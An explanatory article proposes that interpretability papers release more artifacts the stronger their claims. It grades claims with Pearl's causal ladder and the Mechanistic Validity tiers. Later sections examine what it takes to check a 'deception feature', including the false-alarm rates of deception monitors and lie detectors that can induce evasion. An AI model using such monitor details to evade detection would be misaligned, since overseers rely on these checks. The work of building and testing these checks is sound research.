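# Tying required artifact release to the strength of interpretability claims

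## Interpretability claims and the materials behind them

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. One branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, looks inside a trained network for the parts that produce its behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe its aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling a model's behaviour. This research produces interpretability claims, which are statements about what some internal part of a trained model represents or does.

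Suppose a paper reports a feature for deception in a language model, meaning an internal signal that rises when the model deceives someone. (Anthropic has published features of this kind for its Claude 3 Sonnet model.) The paper prints a dozen passages on which the signal is strong, all involving lying. From the paper alone, a reader can confirm little more than that these passages are about lying. The signal might be just as strong on crime novels or on the word "secret", and it might be absent from most of the lies the model tells. To check, the reader would have to measure the signal on other passages, which requires the model, the tool that extracts the signal and the code that connects them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists hand-picked examples among the field's common pitfalls and recommends testing on random or complete slices of data and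 reporting the negative cases.

Under the rule discussed here, the more an interpretability paper claims, the more of the materials behind it the authors would have to release so that others could check the claim. They would have to release little for a paper that reports a correlation, and nearly everything they used for one that claims to give the whole mechanism of a behaviour. No conference, journal or regulator appears to impose such a rule, and no single paper appears to set it out in full. The rule as described here combines parts of separate proposals.

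### What researchers look for inside a model

A neural network does a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the values it computes while processing a particular input. For example, if one unit passes an activation of 4 through a weight of 0.5, the next unit receives an activation of 2. A different input would produce different activations, but the weight would still be 0.5.

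Interpreting a model one neuron at a time works badly because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. A feature is one such direction to which researchers give a meaning. For example, the activations might move along one feature whenever the text mentions Michael Jordan.

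The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model. The SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and then rebuilds the original list as

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here σ is a simple function that sets weak entries to zero, and the W and b terms are numbers the SAE learns in training. The list *z* is much longer than *x*; Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give 32 times as an example. Training pushes almost all of its entries to zero on any one input. With 1,000 activations, such an SAE would have 32,000 entries and might use a few dozen of them for a given word. The dictionary consists of the columns of W_dec and the encoder, which determines when each column is active. A person or another language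 model then reads the passages on which an entry is strongest and labels it, for example, as "deception". This label is a hypothesis added after training, since nothing in the training itself concerned deception.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a behaviour. In a much-studied example, GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others keep the model from attending to the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name into the output.

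*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of work as a cycle in which researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal. One common test is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero, to an average or to its value on another input, and checks whether the behaviour suffers. An ablation with almost no effect is poor evidence that the component was doing nothing, because other components can take over its role. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "Aunt Sally" a later "Aunt" leads the model to predict "Sally". In one study that Sawant and Krejčí review, experimenters ablated the strongest induction head, and weaker ones took over with almost no loss of accuracy.

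Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the example of Mary and John, the experimenter also runs a corrupted sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The experimenter then repeats the corrupted run with the activation of a single component, *k*, taken from the clean run. Lan and colleagues write the usual score as

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with the clean activation at k) − F(corrupted run),

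where F is a measure of the output, such as how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John". If patching one head raises F from −3 to 1, then Δ is 4, and researchers read this as a sign that the head contributes to the behaviour. The score depends on choices that a paper can easily leave out. Lan and colleagues point out that a switch from raw scores to probabilities can change which components rank as important, and that a badly chosen corruption can push the model into states it would not normally reach.

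### What a result rests on

An artifact is anything, other than the paper itself, that someone needs to check a result. Interpretability has no standard list of artifacts, so the list below is based on the methods just described.

| Artifact | What a reader cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the model under study | Whether the reported activations and effects occur at all, and what happens inside the model on any new input |
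| Dictionary, with its encoder | When a feature is active beyond the printed examples, and whether other entries carry the same concept |
| Training data of the dictionary, or an exact description of it | On what kinds of text the feature can be expected to work |
| Prompts, including corrupted versions | Whether the effect depends on one sentence template |
| Evaluation data and the rule for selecting it | How often the feature or circuit fails |
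| Code | Whether the authors computed what the paper describes |
| Logs and raw outputs | Whether the printed numbers come from real runs, and how much they vary |

For a study of a model that anyone can download, naming the exact version meets the first requirement. Published cases show that each of the other rows matters too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving training data. Kissane and colleagues had used chat-formatted text to identify a feature for refusing harmful requests, but the feature failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. Someone who received the dictionary containing that feature without knowing what data it was trained on could test it on the wrong kind of text and mistake the feature for a spurious one.

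Prompts matter as much for circuits. In one standard task, a model completes a span of years with a later year. Sawant and Krejčí report that the circuit that researchers find for this task can change substantially depending on whether the year in the comparison prompt ends in "01" or "00".

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker that reads an interpretability study, runs its code and tries to repeat its results. They applied it to 30 studies, ten from human-written repositories and twenty produced by AI agents. One of the agents' studies, on how a model predicts acronyms, reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, but three reruns each gave about 0.72 because the agent had used only a subset of the examples. Elsewhere, files needed for a key result were missing, and one piece of validation code tested only whether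 an item was on a list, when it should have tested whether the item was valid for the task. Even a careful reading of the reports would not have caught these errors. The full checker agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but agreement fell to about 45% on average when it could not see the code or could not run it. Most of the sample is the work of AI agents and a single expert judged each study, so the failure rates may not carry over to human research.

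### Reproduction and replication

Another team can check a result by reproducing it, which means getting the same result with the authors' artifacts, or by replicating it, which means getting the same result with artifacts the team built itself. Usage varies between fields, but *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) gives a matching definition of reproduction from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing.

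A reproduction catches misreported numbers, missing steps and code that doesn't match the paper's description. It also repeats the authors' choices, so if their prompts were unrepresentative, the rerun's will be too. Replication tests whether the finding holds under other people's choices, and it requires a clear paper but no released artifacts. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite the best-known attempt in machine learning, in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at their code. He succeeded with 63.5% of them, counting a paper as a success when at least three quarters of its claims held up, and with 85% when the original authors helped.

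When a replication fails, the second team often cannot tell whether the finding was wrong or their rebuilt version differed in some detail. Lan and colleagues describe an example from interpretability, in which two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable.

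SAE dictionaries make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of SAEs that their features are unstable across random seeds, the arbitrary starting points of training. A second team that trains its own SAE on the same model may not find the feature that the first team labelled "deception", and its absence would show very little. The original dictionary is therefore nearly essential for testing a claim about one particular feature, but a fresh dictionary is a better test of the broader claim that the model represents deception somewhere.

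Releasing artifacts seems to help others reproduce results. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) cites an earlier study by Gundersen and colleagues that found a reproduction rate of 86% for papers that share both code and data, compared with 33% for papers that share only data. Part of that gap may exist because researchers who choose to share their code are also more careful.

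### The proposals that the rule combines

The idea of grading claims comes from causal inference. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) places claims from interpretability papers on Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association from the effects of intervention and from counterfactuals. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks authors to state the assumptions under which their experiments would support a causal conclusion. Lee and colleagues hold that interpretability has to produce falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims before anyone can use it to evaluate models. Lan and colleagues want a public platform for reproductions, replications and negative results, from which shared guidelines could develop. Bai and colleagues argue that reviewers should examine and run code as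 well as read the paper.

Other fields have mechanisms for artifact release that interpretability could adopt. Computing conferences have tried checklists and badges, mostly voluntary. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reproduces the checklist of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The checklist does not require authors to release code, but it does require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Biology has gone further by making data deposit compulsory, and Lan and colleagues point to one of its reporting standards, MIAME, which sets out the minimum that researchers must report about an experiment with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of many genes at once.

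### How much researchers release now

Nobody seems to have published a release rate for interpretability papers. Sawant and Krejčí came closest, with a scoping review, which maps a field without grading the quality of its studies. They searched arXiv and Google Scholar for work on transformers and related models from 2018 to 2026, with an emphasis on the last two years, and recorded whether each study had an open-source implementation available. They do not report how many did, or how many papers they included. A rate from their sample would probably have overstated how often interpretability papers release code, because their criteria favoured high-impact work with usable tools. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) covers 138 studies of SAEs up to October 2026, but classifies them by dictionary design, operation on features and language task, not by what they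 released.

The remaining figures are for machine learning as a whole. Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded the accepted papers of five conferences from 2021 to 2025, used a language model to find the link to each paper's code, tried to copy the linked repository, and had the language model assess its contents. Three of the five are general machine-learning conferences, and their counts for 2025 are as follows.

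| Conference, 2025 | Papers examined | With training or test code | With model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 3,708 | 1,964 (53%) | 837 (23%) |
| ICML | 3,341 | 1,485 (44%) | 532 (16%) |
| NeurIPS | 5,287 | 2,608 (49%) | 882 (17%) |

Code sharing hardly declined at these three conferences in 2025, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues' own counts, although they describe a marked decline at all five. In 2024, the shares of papers with some code at the three were 53%, 44% and 51%. The clear drop is in training code at NeurIPS, from 47% of papers to 36%.

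*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* gives a more favorable picture, reporting that 64% of empirical papers at five conferences documented both open code and open datasets in 2024, up from 11% in 2014. That figure excludes theoretical papers and relies on what papers document, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues include theory and count code only if they could retrieve it, which is a much stricter test. Their language model found apparent code links in 5,066 NeurIPS 2025 papers, but they could copy only 2,999 repositories, and some of those held no code. A number of the failures were links to other people's tools that the model had misread, but many were links to code that nobody could access.

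Interpretability papers could be above or below these averages. Much of the work uses small open models and shared software, which makes release easy, but some of the most prominent results concern commercial models whose weights stay private. The column for model weights may be more informative, because Hicsonmez and colleagues counted trained models that belong to a paper's own method, which in a paper about an SAE would be the dictionary. This comparison is still loose, since many of the papers in the denominator had no trained model to release.

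## How the strength of a claim can be graded

A rule that ties release to the strength of a claim needs a way to measure that strength, and different people using it should get roughly the same answer. Two existing scales could work, though neither was designed to decide what researchers must release. One is Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues apply to interpretability in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The other is the Mechanistic Validity project's five tiers of evidence.

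### Pearl's causal ladder

Pearl, a computer scientist, arranges questions about cause and effect on a ladder with three rungs. Questions of association ask whether two things occur together. Questions of intervention ask whether changing one thing changes the other. Counterfactual questions ask whether a particular case that has already happened would have turned out differently if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not settle questions on the rung above. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. *What's your Use Case?*, a taxonomy from 2023, divided interpretability claims along these lines.

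Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, and let the outcome *y* be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies.

At the rung of association, a researcher gives the model many prompts and finds that

p(y | h) ≠ p(y),

which means that knowing the activations changes how likely a refusal appears. The researcher may then say that refusal is decodable from this layer. This does not establish that the layer represents or computes refusal, because an earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusals.

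At the rung of intervention, the researcher overwrites a layer's activations with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)), in Pearl's notation, with p(y). If the share of refusals rises from 10% to 80%, the researcher may say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not justify calling the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expecting the same effect on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that trick a model into complying).

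At the counterfactual rung, the researcher starts from one prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse it. The answer applies to that single run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions about how the model works.

The third rung is hard to apply to neural networks. A model's weights and input normally determine all its activations, so rerunning the prompt with one activation replaced shows how that change affects the output. Joshi and colleagues think that this alone does not answer the counterfactual question, because a counterfactual also requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed, but they leave open the question of when activation patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

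For a release rule, it matters more that a strict counterfactual is a rather small claim. "This change would have made the model refuse this prompt" asserts much less than "this is the circuit for refusal", which implies that the circuit is unique. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate problem, called identification, because even evidence from the right rung may fit several answers equally well. Lin and Liu, who audited ten papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims, address the same problem. But when Joshi and colleagues grade papers, they put claims of uniqueness on the third rung too. In practice, their scale therefore has three grades: association, intervention, and everything stronger.

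Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw finer distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They ask whether information is used or merely present, whether a component's role is known or only that it matters, and how the roles fit together. In one of their examples, suddenly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream. An experiment can thus show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues say there is still no general logic for inferring mechanistic claims from results, and they want researchers to revisit the paper's principles repeatedly instead of using them as a fixed checklist. That approach may suit research, but a venue has to settle on a grade by a deadline.

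### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers to find out how closely published wording follows the evidence. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and come from major machine-learning and language-processing venues, their workshops and arXiv. The sample covers the main types of interpretability method but was not formally stratified, so its rates are not estimates for the whole field.

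Each claim received one grade for what the method can establish and another for what the wording asserts. A codebook assigned methods and phrases to grades.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Linear probes, lists of the SAE features that activate, pictures of attention | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
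| 3. Counterfactual or mechanistic | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the output one way, and causal scrubbing tests whether a proposed mechanism fully explains a behaviour. The gap for each claim is

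gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung).

If a paper trains a probe for grammatical number and concludes that the model "encodes" number, its method is on rung 1 and its wording is on rung 3, so the gap is 2. Hedging does not lower the grade, because the codebook treats "may encode" as "encodes".

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, extracted the claims from the papers and graded them, with some human oversight. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) were worded at a higher rung than their method supported. The interval for this figure is 44% to 63%, which accounts for similarity between claims from the same paper. A more conservative recoding gave 47%. Of the 99 claims, 76 were one rung too high, typically because a paper described a patching result in mechanistic language, and 23 were two rungs too high.

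Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, compared with 35% for applied work. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 16 circuit papers and seven applied ones. Joshi and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the difference. Applied papers tend to report how well a system performs, as in "probes fail to generalise", whereas circuit papers describe what happens inside the model and use verbs such as "performs" and "moves".

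Joshi and colleagues warn against taking these figures as evidence that the findings are unreliable. Many researchers use "encodes" informally to mean "is decodable from", and readers who know the convention will not be misled. One paper used to calibrate the grading claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. That claim was stronger than its method could support, but several groups had independently replicated the paper's findings.

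Whether that paper is an exception matters for a release rule. If claims with a gap failed to replicate more often than others, a venue would have good reason to demand more from the papers that make them. The pilot study could have provided some evidence, because its codebook also covered replication status, scored as 0 for a successful replication, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a failure, with claims that nobody had tried to replicate marked as missing. Joshi and colleagues do not report how these scores relate to the gap. Their analysis script includes code to tabulate the two and test for statistical significance, but it is commented out, so it does not run. They don't say why, though there may simply have been too few replication attempts. For now, the case for grading wording rests on the argument that strong claims need more checking, without evidence that they fail more often.

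### The tiers of Mechanistic Validity

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* page sets out a scale for grading the evidence behind a claim about a mechanism. The project dates its overall taxonomy to 16 May 2026, and the main pages of its website name no author. The approach borrows from GRADE, a system used in medicine that rates evidence from high to very low and lists the reasons for raising or lowering a rating. The project prefers tiers to a numerical score because a number such as 0.73 would suggest a precision that the evidence lacks.

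A claim reaches a tier only if it meets all the conditions for that tier and for those below it.

| Tier | Minimum evidence added at this tier | Example given by the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined entity, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement | A probe result with no intervention |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same total size; the effect is large enough to matter; the claim is stated at a level that fits the evidence | Most published circuits |
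| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behaviour within a stated tolerance; ablation affects this behaviour much more than others; the result holds across at least two prompt templates, ablation methods or random seeds; the measurement is reliable and compared with a published reference | Induction heads |
| 4. Triangulated | At least two methods with different assumptions agree; the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompt or in another model size; at least two of three or more independent predictions have come true | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
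| 5. Validated (within scope) | The function of every component is known; a new quantitative prediction has come true; tests cover the limits of the claim and a representative set of inputs | A small model trained on modular addition |

The fourth tier also requires a measure of how much different search procedures agree. The project uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components that both procedures find divided by the number that at least one finds. If two procedures each find 20 components and have 10 in common, the similarity is 10/30, or about 0.33. Running activation patching twice with different settings does not count as two methods, because a faulty assumption in activation patching would spoil both runs.

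The fifth tier is much harder to reach because it requires a complete account. Researchers were able to explain every weight matrix of the model in the modular-addition example, but that model has one layer and does a single kind of arithmetic. Nobody has done the same for a circuit with dozens of components in a real language model. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* therefore recommend the second or third tier as the default for circuit work on one model and one task, and describe both as publishable.

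There are two further verdicts besides the tiers. A claim is "underdetermined" if the evidence fits two or more explanations about equally well. The project's example is a circuit that helps a model complete the documentation of a computer program. The circuit might track which variable name belongs to which argument or just copy from a fixed position, and nobody has tested the prompts on which the two explanations predict different outputs. A claim is "disconfirmed" if one of its predictions fails, if the effect turns out to be an artefact of the measurement, or if the thing it names cannot be separated from something else.

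The project also applies a weakest-link rule. It assesses each claim for five types of validity:

- construct validity, which concerns whether the claim describes a coherent thing;
- internal validity, which concerns whether the mechanism causes the behaviour;
- external validity, which concerns how far the result extends;
- measurement validity, which concerns whether the instruments are reliable;
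- interpretive validity, which concerns whether the explanation fits the evidence.

Each type of evidence sets a maximum grade, and the claim cannot be graded above the lowest of these. A circuit with excellent causal evidence but unreliable measurements therefore stays at Proposed. Averaging the grades would let the strong experiments hide the unreliable measurements.

### One sentence on both scales

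Joshi and colleagues' codebook lists "This feature represents the concept of deception" as an example of a claim on the third rung. If the only evidence is a dozen passages on which the feature is strongly active, the method is on rung 1 and the gap is 2. If the researchers also steer the model with the feature and its answers become more deceptive, the method moves up to rung 2 while the claim stays on rung 3, so the gap shrinks to 1.

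The passages would support the lowest grade on the tier scale, Proposed, for the same sentence, provided that the researchers also report a measurement and a prediction that could fail. Steering alone would not raise the grade, because the written conditions for the second tier require an ablation with a random control. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features, which uses deception as a recurring example, places such features as a class between Proposed and Causally suggestive. It objects that the best-known evidence is circular, because the passages used to label a feature are also used as evidence for the label.

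The sentence is at the top of one scale and near the bottom of the other because the claim rung measures what the words assert, while the tier measures how much evidence there is. A release rule based on tiers would therefore be backwards, requiring the least from a paper that made a sweeping claim on thin evidence and the most from a paper whose claim had already passed many tests. The tier can also change after publication as other teams confirm or refute the claim, but a conference has to decide what to require before it publishes the paper.

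The tiers could still help determine what evidence a claim needs. To say that a feature represents deception, as opposed to crime fiction or sarcasm, researchers would have to show that it is specific to deception, and the third tier is the first to require specificity. To say that a circuit is the complete mechanism, they would need evidence close to the fifth tier. The tiers give a list of tests that outsiders should be able to repeat, and the wording of the claim determines how far down the list the tests must go.

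### Whether graders agree

Having to release artifacts can be burdensome, so authors would contest grades that seemed arbitrary. Joshi and colleagues tested whether grades are consistent by having seven language models grade the same 186 claims with the same codebook and worked examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Before looking at the data, they set 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement.

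| What the seven models judged | Agreement (alpha) | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rung of the method | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Rung of the wording | 0.56 | 34.4% |

The grades for method passed the threshold, but those for wording did not. The seven models disagreed about which rung the wording belonged on for about two thirds of the claims. Agreement was not much higher on the yes-or-no question of whether the wording exceeded the method, where all seven gave the same answer for 47.8% of the claims.

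The choice of grader also changed the overall result. DeepSeek V3 graded 34% of claims as worded more strongly than their method supports, while Mistral Large graded 66% that way. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 53.5% in the original session, where it had search tools and human oversight, but 42% when it graded each claim from a fixed prompt. An author would be almost twice as likely to face a complaint about a claim if the grader were Mistral Large rather than DeepSeek V3.

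Human graders might do better or worse than the seven models. The models were probably trained on much of the same interpretability literature, so, as Joshi and colleagues note, they could share mistakes that inflate their agreement. In a separate check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% of the annotations needed no correction. This suggests that the claims were mostly extracted accurately, but it does not show that two experts would independently choose the same rung.

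Claims are hard to grade partly because the field has not settled what its verbs mean. Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, above "mediates", but the checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, the lowest rung. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* reverses the codebook's order. It allows "encodes" and "represents" for claims about representation and reserves "mediates" for stronger, causal claims. A researcher who wrote "encodes" could therefore have to release many artifacts or very few, depending on which document the venue had adopted.

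The tiers have similar problems, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether different people assign the same tier to the same claim. The project's own pages are inconsistent in places. Its page on verdicts lists the circuits for completing a span of years and for suppressing copied words as Mechanistically supported, but Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* put both one tier lower. They also grade the documentation circuit as Causally suggestive, although the page on verdicts uses it as an example of an underdetermined claim. The conditions for the third tier vary too. Its main description requires sufficiency under at least one ablation method, while Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 3* lowers a claim to the second tier if its sufficiency depends on the method. A circuit that is sufficient under one kind of ablation but not another could therefore receive either grade. The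 circuit for Mary and John depends on the ablation method in this way, and Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of it gives it a grade between the two tiers.

Graders would agree more often if they graded only the method, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule. A paper that used a probe to claim that a model "represents deception" would count as a study of association and would have to release few artifacts.

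A better option is to have authors declare the grade themselves. Under Joshi and colleagues' checklist, authors already state which rung their method reaches and which their claim requires, then strengthen the method or weaken the claim if the two do not match. The audit procedure in Mechanistic Validity likewise starts with a check for a declared level and later flags sentences that go beyond it. Reviewers would still disagree about some of those sentences. But if authors could respond to a complaint by changing "encodes" to "is decodable from", a mistaken grade would usually lead only to a small edit, and authors would have to release additional artifacts only if they insisted on the stronger wording.

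Venues could also replace some judgments about wording with narrower questions. Lan and colleagues built an auditing tool in which a language model compares a claimed minimal circuit with a list of guidelines. In their toy example, the explanation met most of the guidelines but not the two that call for testing several random initialisations and exploring ties between equally good components during pruning. Graders can more easily check whether researchers ran a test than decide what "encodes" implies, although the example does not measure how often different graders would agree.

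Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Joshi and colleagues estimate that all 1,468 gradings in their study, including those by an eighth model that did not finish, cost about $139, or less than ten cents each. A venue could afford to have several models grade every paper and send only the disputed claims to a person.

### Abstract, body or press statement

In the pilot study, claims in abstracts were inflated about as often as claims elsewhere in the papers, even though abstracts are short and have to attract readers. The wording was stronger than the method supported in 72 of 135 claims from abstracts (53.3%) and 27 of 51 from elsewhere (52.9%).

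This comparison covers different claims in different places, so it cannot show whether authors state the same finding more strongly in the abstract than in the results section. The location labels were also a weak point, since most corrections in the check of 43 claims concerned where a claim appeared. Still, the result gives a venue no reason to think that authors word their claims more carefully in the body of a paper than in the abstract.

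Grading a paper's few main claims would be fairer than grading only its abstract or every sentence. The venue would grade the strongest wording of each claim wherever it appears, and let authors correct wording they did not intend. If it graded only the abstract, authors could keep their strongest wording for the introduction. If it graded every sentence, authors may write "the circuit" in one place and acknowledge in another that other circuits may exist, and the codebook's rule is to take the strong phrase at face value. Papers in the pilot study had an average of 3.7 claims each, so grading the main claims would be manageable.

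Press statements are harder to grade. Joshi and colleagues did not grade any, so their study does not show whether announcements make stronger claims than papers. An announcement may also appear months after the review, and a press officer or company may write it. A venue could ask authors to keep their own announcements within the grade they declared, but it could not grade a statement that nobody had yet written.

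## What is needed to check that a feature represents deception

Someone who reports a "deception feature" could be claiming that the feature is active on deceptive text, that it is inactive on everything else, that changing it changes how often the model deceives people, or that monitoring it can reveal deception while people are using the model. A paper can have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others, and outsiders need different materials to check each one.

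### What it means for a feature to be active

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the equations of the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. They first multiplied the model's activations by a constant, chosen so that the squared length of the list *x* would average *D*, the number of entries in the list. For feature number *n*, the encoder then computes

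z_n = max(0, w_n · x + b_n),

where w_n is a list of *D* learned weights (one row of W_enc in the equations given earlier) and b_n is a single learned number. The feature contributes z_n d_n to the rebuilt list x̂, where its direction, d_n, is the matching column of W_dec. For a dictionary of *F* features, training minimises the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (z_1‖d_1‖ + z_2‖d_2‖ + … + z_F‖d_F‖).

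The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations so that most features stay at zero on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying each *z* by the length of its direction prevents training from reducing the penalty by making activations tiny and directions very long. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts, and Anthropic used 5.

"Feature *n* is active" therefore means only that z_n is above zero at some token. If w_n · x is 3 and b_n is −2, then z_n is 1 and the feature is active. Someone who left out the normalisation constant, and so used activations half as large, would get 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and record the feature as inactive. The number *n* is just as easy to misuse, because it refers to a position in one particular dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier result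 that retraining on the same model and data changes about 70% of the features.

Claims about deception usually concern whole answers, so a paper also has to explain how it combines a feature's activations on individual tokens into a judgment about an answer. Suppose a feature is active on one in 1,000 tokens of honest text, at random. If one active token is enough to flag an answer, the feature will flag about 18% of honest answers that are 200 tokens long. If the rule uses the average activation over the answer instead, it may flag almost none of them.

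A reader needs only w_n, b_n, d_n and the normalisation constant to test one feature, which is 2*D* + 2 numbers. For a model with 4,096 activations at each layer, that is 8,194 numbers, compared with hundreds of millions in a typical dictionary for such a model. But the reader could not tell from these whether other features represent the same concept, or whether the authors had picked the best of many similar ones.

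### Four claims and the materials for each

Checking any of the four claims requires the exact model version, the layer, the encoder and decoder, the normalisation constant and the feature's index. The table, based on the methods in this section, lists what else a checker needs.

| Claim | What a checker measures | Further artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active on deceptive text | Share of deceptive answers on which it is active | Deceptive answers and the definition used to pick them; the rule for counting an answer as flagged; the cases the feature missed |
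| It is silent otherwise | Share of honest answers on which it is active | Random passages as well as top ones; honest text about lying; the labelling procedure |
| Changing it changes deceptive behaviour | Rate of deception at each steering strength, compared with unrelated features | Steering code and strengths; prompts; all outputs, including failures and incoherent ones |
| It would reveal deception in use | Share of alarms that are true | Answers typical of real use; an estimate of how common deception is; a threshold fixed in advance |

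Honest text about lying is the hardest test of whether a feature stays inactive when it should. A history of fraud, a detective novel and a model's refusal to write a scam email are all about deception but don't deceive the reader. A feature that represents the topic of deception rather than the act would be active on all three.

The labelling procedure matters because a label depends on the passages used to write it. If those passages include only the feature's strongest activations, the label may fit only those activations. A checker who knows which model wrote the label, and what instructions and passages it was given, can test whether different passages would have produced a different label.

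For steering, the experimenter replaces z_n with a chosen value *c*. Templeton and colleagues leave the part of *x* that the dictionary fails to reconstruct as it was, so the new activations are

x′ = x + (c − z_n) d_n.

They do this at every token, often with *c* set to several times the highest value they had observed. Any large enough intervention will disturb a model, so a change in its behaviour is evidence about deception only if unrelated features do not have the same effect at the same strength.

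### How many alarms would be true

Suppose a feature is active on 90% of deceptive answers and 2% of honest ones, and that one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the feature is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 1,998 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of the 2,088 answers on which it is active, or about 4%, are deceptive.

In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are deceptive, *s* the share of deceptive answers that the feature flags and *f* the share of honest answers that it flags, then

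share of alarms that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

When deception is rare, the share of alarms that are true depends far more on *f* than on *s*. In the example, raising *s* from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting *f* from 2% to 0.1% would increase it to 47%.

A paper's list of top-activating examples doesn't show *f*, the share of honest answers that the feature flags. If lies activate the feature strongly and honest answers activate it weakly, the top 20 passages will all be lies, whether the feature flags 2% of honest answers or 0.02%. An outsider with the model and the dictionary can run the feature on honest answers and count how many it flags. If it flags none of 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest answers with none flagged.

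*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports error rates for a detector that combined 1,598 features. The researchers chose features from existing feature dictionaries whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit", then trained a simple classifier on how active those features were over an answer. On data not used in training, the classifier caught most lies while flagging 0.1% of honest answers. To catch more than 99% of lies, it had to flag more than 10% of honest answers. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, at least a third of the alarms would be correct at the first setting, but fewer than 1% at the second. A single feature would probably do worse, and either detector could do worse on conversations unlike the test data.

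### The Claude 3 Sonnet features

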